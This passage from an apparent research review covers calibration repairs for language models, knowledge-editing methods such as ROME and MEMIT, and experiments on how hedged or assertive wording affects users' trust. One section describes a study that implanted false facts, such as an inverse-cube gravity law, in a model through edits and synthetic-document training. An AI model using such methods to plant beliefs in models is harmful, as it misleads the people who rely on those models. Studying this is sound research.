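The cheapest repair, temperature scaling, leaves the model's weights alone. A model produces a raw score $z$ for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. The developer divides all the scores by one number first:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

Temperature scaling with a temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses $T$ using a set of questions with known answers. In the worked example of reward training, splits of 70/30, 60/40 and 55/45 became 99/1, 92/8 and 77/23. A temperature of 5.7 brings all three back to within a percentage point of their original values. Temperature scaling does not reduce accuracy, because the most probable answer stays the same.

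Temperature scaling cannot improve a model's judgment. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested it on Gemma-2-9B, which had to predict how often raters would prefer one response to another. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.129 to 0.083 and left the model's choices unchanged. Training with a Brier reward gave a slightly higher ECE of 0.088, but the model agreed with the majority of raters 87% of the time instead of 81% and had a better Brier score.

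*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* compares temperature scaling with further fine-tuning. The researchers used ordinary SFT to train four assistants on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), though the version they tested has no explicit calibration term. The table gives results on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

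| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

CFT improved calibration more than temperature scaling did in all four models and slightly raised accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a science test from a different source, temperature scaling matched or beat CFT in two of the four models, so some of CFT's advantage came from training on similar questions.

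A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It groups answers by confidence and pulls the confidence in each group towards that group's accuracy. The Tulu model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. But its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only about two points, so the larger gain probably comes more from something specific to the training sources, perhaps similar questions in the training and test sets, than from better knowledge.

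This study comes closest to checking whether a model keeps its style after the repair. GPT-4 compared open-ended responses from the repaired and original models, and preferred the CFT version 52% of the time for Tulu, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for OLMo and 47% for Mistral, so the repair did not consistently make responses worse overall. However, GPT-4 judged overall preference rather than warmth, and the researchers measured calibration only on multiple-choice questions. A direct test would apply the repair to a model already fine-tuned for warmth, then measure its warmth, its accuracy with users who state false beliefs, and its calibration in conversation.

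### Measuring calibration as a matter of routine

Companies have little reason to adopt these methods while nobody reports how poorly calibrated models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration goes unreported because of convention, not difficulty. Calculating a calibration score requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most popular benchmarks already supply both. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw, like omitting basic training settings.

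Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's paper makes an argument without new experiments, but their proposal would take little effort to try. Ideally, the column would give a Brier score beside the ECE and identify the kind of confidence measured. They also want standard tests of stated confidence, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to agree on how to define confidence in a whole open-ended response, or even what makes one correct.

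## Experiments on editing single facts without retraining

Most of the remedies described so far retrain a model on thousands of examples. If knowledge editing worked as intended, a developer could instead correct a chatbot's false claims one at a time without changing its style.

### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

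Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the researchers record all the internal activity without changing anything. In the second, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which makes the correct next word, "Seattle", much less likely. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one piece of internal activity from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that piece must carry much of the information.

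The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little from attention, which moves information between tokens.

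Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer's weight matrix $W$ as a memory. A vector $k$, the key, represents the subject, and the product $Wk$, the value, represents what the layer recalls about it. To change a fact, they need a new matrix $W'$ that returns a new value $v$ for that key and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, the task is to

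$$\text{minimise } \|W'K-V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k=v$$

Let $C=KK^{\top}$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. The original matrix already minimises the error without the constraint, so $WC=VK^{\top}$. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero then gives $(W'-W)C=\Lambda k^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$, and the condition $W'k=v$ fixes $\Lambda$. The result is

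$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The researchers compute the key by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the layer's activity. They find the value by optimising a vector to make the new answer likely. A second term in the optimisation objective keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the edit changes the building's stated location without changing what kind of thing the model says it is.

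### A worked example with two keys

The formula also gives the effect of an edit on any other key $q$:

$$W'q=Wq+(v-Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Suppose vectors have only two components, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The edit should make $k=(1,0)$ return $v=(0,1)$. Then $v-Wk=(-1,1)$, and the new matrix is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

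The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to the edited key and still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.8,0.6)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0,1.4)$. If that key belonged to a similar building in another city, the edit would have damaged a fact it was not meant to change.

The matrix $C$ gives some protection by steering the edit away from keys that occur often in ordinary text. If $(0.8,0.6)$ were overwhelmingly common, the edit would leave its output almost unchanged but disturb other outputs instead, and $(0,1)$ would now return about $(1.33,-0.33)$. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and much more room to keep facts apart, but it also stores far more facts. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025) links a fact's vulnerability to similarities of this kind, including how close the vectors for different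 relations are, and to crowding among the vectors that represent answers.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they wrote so that a model could not have known them already. The results for GPT-2 XL show how ROME compares with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer:

| Version | Prefers the new claim to the old | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
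|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the claim | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Edited with ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model produce the new claim, but the model also applied it to other subjects. ROME mostly avoided this. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. It still misidentified the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

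ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Its success also doesn't prove that tracing found where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works.

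### Editing many facts, or storing corrections outside the model

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for correcting many facts at once. It spreads its changes over several layers and handled about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact, which lets it solve for a whole batch together. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

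Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in an external memory and uses them when a question seems to match. Retrieval is simpler. It stores each correction as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The model then gets the right answer from the prompt rather than from its weights, but the longer prompt slows the reply.

### How researchers test an edit

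Researchers usually score edits on four properties. The table illustrates them with an edit that corrects the name of photographer Grete Stern's husband to Horacio Coppola.

| Property | What the score counts | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | New answers to the edited questions | To whom was Grete Stern married? |
| Generalisation | New answers to rewordings of them | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? |
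| Locality | Unchanged answers to unrelated questions | When was the clock tower built in London? |
| Portability | Right answers to questions that depend on the new fact | Who was Horacio Coppola's wife? |

All four concern what a model answers. None of them checks how confident it is or how certain it sounds.

For years, papers on model editing reported reliability close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that much of this came from lenient testing. They collected 19,249 questions from three well-known datasets, edited a model to correct the ones it got wrong, and asked those again the way ordinary question-answering tests do. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% on the usual editing tests. Two of the six, GRACE and WISE, which use external or added memory, lowered the average considerably; the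 other four averaged 52%.

The largest flaw in the tests was how they handled the model's output. They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, whatever the model would have written. A model that gets the first word wrong can therefore still score well on the second. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and a test that stopped after "April 1st" would have marked it correct.

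The tests' largest flaw was that they did not let the model finish its answer. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, fixing this alone lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Two smaller flaws were that the tests used the same prompt for editing and testing, and that they gave partial credit for wrong answers that shared words with the right one.

| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Reliability in the usual test | Reliability in the realistic test |
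|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |

A single correction with ROME or MEMIT therefore works about two times in three on this model. That is useful, but too unreliable to trust without checking the result. The flaw in the older tests matters particularly for chatbots trained to be engaging, because they rarely give answers of only two words.

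### What happens after many edits

Models usually need more than one correction. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average reliability across the methods and three models fell to 9.3%. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero. Single-layer fine-tuning kept a reliability of 40.5% but severely damaged unrelated knowledge. Sequential editing put MEMIT at a disadvantage because it works best when it makes all its edits at once, but even in a single batch its reliability stayed below 30%. An earlier study, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), found that general abilities survive only a few dozen edits with most methods.

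Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a reason. A layer's activity varies strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. At every layer they list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction was at least four million times as strong as the weakest. They measure the damage from an edit relative to the normal signal in each direction:

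$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the change the edit causes in direction $k$, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal there over $n$ samples. A change of 0.01 is 1% of a signal of size 1, but ten times a signal of size 0.001. If successive edits cause changes in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

This result is mathematically sound because it follows almost directly from the definition of $R_k$, but it is less clear whether it explains the collapse. The model may make little use of its weakest directions, and if so, a large relative change in them would do no harm. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. They found that greater distortion went with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but the correlation for AlphaEdit was only −0.20 and could be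 due to chance.

Their experiments are stronger than their theory. They tested nine methods that change or add parameters, let the models answer freely, and had another language model grade the answers. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, after a sequence of edits. SCR is a simple retrieval method.

| Version | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
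|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 38% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

An unedited model should score 100% on locality under the formal definition, because nothing has changed. Here it scores 15.5%, so the figures presumably count correct answers to unrelated questions. If so, AlphaEdit's 8% means that the edited model answers about half as many of these questions correctly as before, which is bad but a smaller loss than a locality score of 8% would normally suggest.

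Retrieval outperformed every parameter-changing method in all the conditions that Ren and colleagues compared. This is partly because retrieval puts the right answer in the prompt, which makes the task easier. This difference in difficulty hardly matters to a developer who only wants the chatbot to stop making a particular mistake.

The editing methods, except AlphaEdit, also harmed abilities unrelated to the edited facts. After 100 edits with ROME, the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tests was close to zero. AlphaEdit left these scores almost unchanged, so changing a model's weights does not inevitably cause this damage.

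### Evidence that long sequences can stay stable

Two other studies from 2026 report much better results over long sequences of edits. One of them, *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined editors such as UltraEdit and RLEdit that remain stable over 20,000 edits. These editors all rescale each new edit using the running average and spread of all previous ones, and performance collapsed immediately without this step. When the step was included, the second half of a sequence went better after the first half than on its own, so early edits helped later ones.

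They argue that each edit improves the estimate of what a typical edit looks like, which makes the updates interfere less with one another. They prove that the updates become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size if the statistics they track drift more and more slowly.

This conflicts with the worst case that Ren and colleagues consider, in which all edits point in the same direction. The total of 10,000 equal changes would then be 10,000 times the size of one, but only 100 times if the changes were perpendicular to one another. Ren and colleagues did not test UltraEdit or RLEdit, so their experiments cannot show that all parameter editing fails in long sequences.

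In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a different source, the strongest components of a model's weight matrices. They found that these components carry most of Llama 3's general ability. Random changes to them did sharp damage, while equally large changes to the weakest components did little. Their method, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that affects the strong components. With REVIVE, MEMIT still had an efficacy score of 83.45% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, and REVIVE kept working in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

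Ren and colleagues blame weak directions in the layer's activity, while Zhang and colleagues blame strong directions in its weights, so both theories could be partly right. But REVIVE steers edits away from the strong components of the weights, and the models keep working. That favours Zhang and colleagues' account, at least as a guide to repairing MEMIT.

The success rates are harder to compare, because Zhang and colleagues use the field's standard benchmarks and efficacy scores, and Yang and colleagues found scores of this kind to be inflated. Long sequences of edits no longer have to ruin a model, but it is still unclear how many of those 10,000 corrections a user would see in a free-form answer.

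### How firmly a model holds an edited fact

A model may state an edited fact when asked directly, then abandon it later in the conversation. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) tested edited models in conversation. One model had been edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model said he is a biologist and gave confused answers about the book. In 22% of samples, edited models retracted the new claim but did not settle on either the new or the old one.

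Editing a fact may leave the old one in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with ROME and MEMIT, then looked for the smallest set of weights they could switch off to undo the edits. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the same 10% of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more likely than the new one in 82% of the ROME edits not used in the search. They conclude that an edit sends such a strong signal to later layers that it drowns out the original fact without erasing it. This would explain why related facts often fail to change.

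Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough test of what they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

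One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that really held this belief should use it when writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and should defend it when someone objects. The results differed clearly by method:

- AlphaEdit did poorly nearly everywhere. It often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others as they were. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to it, because the researchers had to chop a detailed story into single-sentence edits.
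- Prompted models used the false fact in practical tasks but often gave it up when challenged.
- Models trained on the documents used the fact in distant tasks and kept to it through a four-turn debate with another model. They even held on when told that their training had included something false.

Blatant falsehoods were the exception. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

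The method that worked best was therefore further training, which editing was supposed to make unnecessary. Implanting one fact this way took 80,000 documents. As a side effect, the model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions unless training included the web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document.

Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods, which conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge. A true correction should fit better and might need less effort. Yet Ren and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they edited reasoning models. The edited models produced the right next word, but their step-by-step reasoning often returned to the outdated fact, sometimes through a plausible explanation they had made up.

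### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

If a company corrects facts in a model before training it to adopt a new style, the corrections have to survive that training. Two studies that first appeared in 2025 measured how well edits survive other kinds of fine-tuning.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods, numbers of edits and kinds of fine-tuning. The training data were commonsense questions or questions that require several facts, all unrelated to the edits. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after training on the commonsense questions. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed.

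| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The effect of later fine-tuning on edited facts varies. Full fine-tuning barely affected MEMIT's edits in GPT-J and made some failed edits in GPT-2 XL succeed, but it removed about four fifths of the successful ones in Llama 2. MEND, a method in which a second network computes the edits, lost 18 or 19 points on each of four models after a variant of LoRA training.

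Fine-tuning usually reduced AlphaEdit's success rate more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. AlphaEdit puts new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that later training can therefore overwrite those directions without raising its loss.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and tracked 100 others that it already knew well. They then trained the edited models in four ways: on web text, on factual statements, on classifying film reviews, and on instructions and responses (SFT).

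Editing alone reduced the share of native facts that the model retained from 100% to about 80%, and none of the four kinds of training lowered it much further. The model retained edited facts less well. ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest after SFT and after training on web text or film reviews, but ROME retained the most after training on factual statements, perhaps because these had the same format as its edits. MALMEN, which like MEND uses a second network, retained the most overall and roughly matched the native facts in three of the four cases. SFT on Llama 3 8B produced similar results.

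SFT is the closest of these to warmth fine-tuning, but neither study trained a model on a style. A warm dataset might do less damage because it contains few competing facts, or more because it changes how every answer begins. A careful developer would edit facts after the style training, or at least retest every correction afterward.

Freezing part of the model might also help preserve edits. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, the edited facts survived as well as the native ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, training only the layers without edits removed more edits than training all the layers. The studies chose different layers, models and data, so the safest layers to train probably depend on the model and the data.

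### Confidence after an edit

Several studies report a form of token confidence, the probability a model gives to its answers after an edit. In the CounterFact experiment, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a probability 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one before the edit. After ROME, the false answer's probability was 97.9 points higher. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and gave the new ones 87% after ROME and 61% after MEMIT.

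These increases are large, yet *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that editing makes models underconfident. The two findings are compatible. For example, if an edited model gives the new answer nearly every time but with an average probability of 87%, it is underconfident by more than ten points relative to how often it gives the intended answer. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that editing changes token probabilities directly, without regard to the frequencies the model learned in pretraining. According to the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, those frequencies keep a base model calibrated.

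Whether an edited model is overconfident depends on whether its answers are scored against the edit or against the real world. The new claims in CounterFact are false, so a model that assigns one of them a probability of 87% is underconfident by the first standard and grossly overconfident by the second. When an edit replaces a false claim with a true one, the two standards agree.

An edit can also make a model highly confident in the new answer on related questions where that answer is wrong. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model might answer "Paris" when asked which country the tower is in. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measured this effect in GPT-J with questions that build on the edited fact but have a different answer. On these questions, the average probability the model gave the new answer rose from 0.27% before editing to 41%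 after editing with ROME.

The clearest evidence about unedited facts comes from *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026). Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with its own answers about other subjects. The model had to choose between its own answer and the passage's, and Anand measured its confidence by how strongly it preferred one over the other.

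One editing method, a cautious form of LoRA, left accuracy on MMLU unchanged at 62.75% but made the model's confidence a much worse guide to which choices were right. Among the quarter of choices where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no such effect, so disturbing the weights does not alone explain the result. MEMIT did similar harm and also lowered MMLU accuracy by two points.

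When Anand gave the model a mixture of correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents, its accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT, a drop that users would notice. The mixture was harsher than ordinary search results. The LoRA edits also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the experiment directly shows that training can damage a model's confidence while leaving an accuracy score unchanged. It also complicates combining editing with retrieval, since a heavily edited model may be worse at using the retrieved text that would correct its remaining errors.

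All these figures concern probabilities. There appears to be no published measurement of whether an edit changes how a model expresses its certainty, for example whether it says "I think" less often about the corrected fact, or whether the confidence percentage it states still matches its accuracy. A simple experiment would be to correct a few hundred real errors in a chatbot, ask about them in ordinary conversation before and after the edits, and have people rate how certain the answers sound.

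### Why correcting one claim leaves overconfidence in place

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions, sounds 95% sure every time and gets 8,000 right. Its developer finds 100 of the errors and corrects them with no side effects. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 14. Closing the gap would take 1,500 corrections. The developer couldn't use the chatbot's confidence to find those errors, because it is the same for every answer.

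The mathematics of ROME also implies that editing a single fact leaves general habits of phrasing alone. The key represents a subject, and the edit affects other inputs only as far as their keys resemble it. A phrase like "There is no question about it" can follow an answer about any subject, so no single key controls it. Editing methods are designed to leave such habits alone, and an edit that changed the phrase everywhere would fail the test of locality.

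To change a model's general tendency, a developer has to train on many cases that share it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to programming assistants that recommend nonexistent software packages, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. Correcting the names one by one would not solve the problem, because the model can always invent another.

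BOUND first finds the parts of the model that most affect its preference for invented software packages over real ones. It then trains small LoRA adapters there, using an objective with terms that reward real packages, penalise invented ones and keep other behaviour close to the original. Across three models, the rate of invented packages fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new prompts of the same kind. The reduction was smaller on other tasks, at 34.0% when the models recommended installation commands and 12.8% when they wrote code.

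Liu and colleagues call this model editing, and the add-ons average only 731 kilobytes. It is a targeted form of fine-tuning, and it works because it teaches the model a distinction instead of a fact. Correcting overconfidence would need the same kind of training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one version, which samples a model's answers to many questions, adds hedges that match how consistent the answers are, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The method is meant to change how the model expresses certainty on every subject without changing the claims themselves, the reverse of a knowledge edit.

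## Experiments on how style changes users' trust

The harm an overconfident style does depends on how readers respond to it. Researchers have therefore shown people answers in different styles and recorded how much they believed, accepted and checked those answers.

### Measuring trust calibration

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. One group of readers sees the answers worded assertively and accepts 72 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Another group sees the same answers with hedges and accepts 68 right ones and 10 wrong ones.

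| Measure | Assertive version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 92 | 78 |
| Over-reliance (share of the 25 wrong answers accepted) | 80% | 40% |
| Under-reliance (share of the 75 right answers rejected) | 4% | 9% |
| Correct decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 77 | 83 |

Readers of the hedged version make six more correct decisions, although a company that counted only accepted answers would prefer the assertive version. Those readers accept ten fewer wrong answers but reject four more right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is $3+20c$ for the assertive version and $7+10c$ for the hedged one, so the hedged version does less harm whenever $c$ is above 0.4.

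Readers of the assertive version accepted right answers 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For readers of the hedged version, the gap was 51 points, so the hedges helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the hedges had only made readers more sceptical of everything, both acceptance rates would have fallen and the gap would have stayed about the same.

Experiments measure trust, liking (how good people find the answers and whether they would use the chatbot again) and agreement (how often people's final answers match the chatbot's). These measures ignore whether the chatbot's answers are correct, so only a measure of correct reliance (whether people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones) can show whether a style helps or harms users.

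### How sure readers are and how sure the model is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

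The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78), but the readers' estimates did little better than chance (0.59 or 0.60). In the invented example, acceptance has an AUROC of 0.58 for the assertive version and 0.75 for the hedged one. On the MMLU questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

That overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they picked many hard questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The difference in AUROC is harder to explain this way, because the models and the readers judged the same answers.

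In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the models had written at three levels of certainty and three lengths. Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest version was only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons.

Readers were much less confident in answers that sounded unsure. They were more confident in longer explanations, but the added length did not help them spot errors (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements). Training that makes answers longer could therefore raise trust in both right and wrong answers. Warmth training does not necessarily have this effect, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter answers than the original models.

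The certainty levels differed in content as well as tone. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrongly suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction. An invented doubt like this could sway readers as much as the hedged wording itself. Only the bare statements differed in wording alone.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This is a simulation, since nobody saw matched wording throughout, but it suggests that matching the wording to the model's confidence would help readers judge its answers.

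But it did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who can't find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Hedges that send people to check

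In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. One group got no other help. The other three also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses and attributed to a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was identical, so the experiment varied only the wording.

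| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system's answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Intention to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
| Accuracy of people's final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

(The agreement figure for people without AI shows how often they reached the system's answer on their own.)

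First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of them. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in people's intention to use the system, so these results do not prove that the first person works better.

People who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system, but they trusted it about as much as other participants did, giving it similar ratings for ability and honesty. A company that judged the hedges by users' willingness to return would drop them, even though they raised people's accuracy by nine points.

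The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Hedges helped because they made people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported using the system's answer 57% of the time when it was hedged and 73% when it was not, and they searched the internet more often when it was hedged (34% against 23%).

A rough calculation suggests that the gain came mainly from people agreeing less often with wrong answers. If the averages in the table were simple proportions, first-person hedges would have raised agreement with right answers from about 95% to 98% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from about 67% to 52%. These figures are approximate because the averages are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to less over-reliance.

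When a system is wrong half the time, almost anything that gets people to check its answers is worthwhile. The people without AI did best, and 93% of them searched the internet. If the system had been right 95% of the time, random hedges might only have wasted people's time or led them to reject correct answers.

### Plain answers and early mistakes

Most chatbot answers contain no phrase about certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people read such answers. They showed 25 Americans hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer, which they hadn't seen, or look it up.

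Participants relied on answers nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. Training a chatbot to drop its hedges therefore makes it sound almost as certain as training it to say "definitely".

Further groups of 25 saw full answers and played 50 rounds, getting feedback after each. They won a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead.

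| How the agent's wording matched its accuracy | Average accuracy while wording was misleading | Average accuracy in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched | n/a | 97% over all rounds |
| Five wrong answers sounded certain in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded unsure in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

People recovered completely from an agent that had been too modest, but not from one that had been too sure, even after it had worded its confidence accurately for 30 rounds. Jones and colleagues found that people need feedback to discount an unreliable chatbot, but in this experiment even quick feedback was not enough. The groups were small, though, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so ordinary users might do worse.

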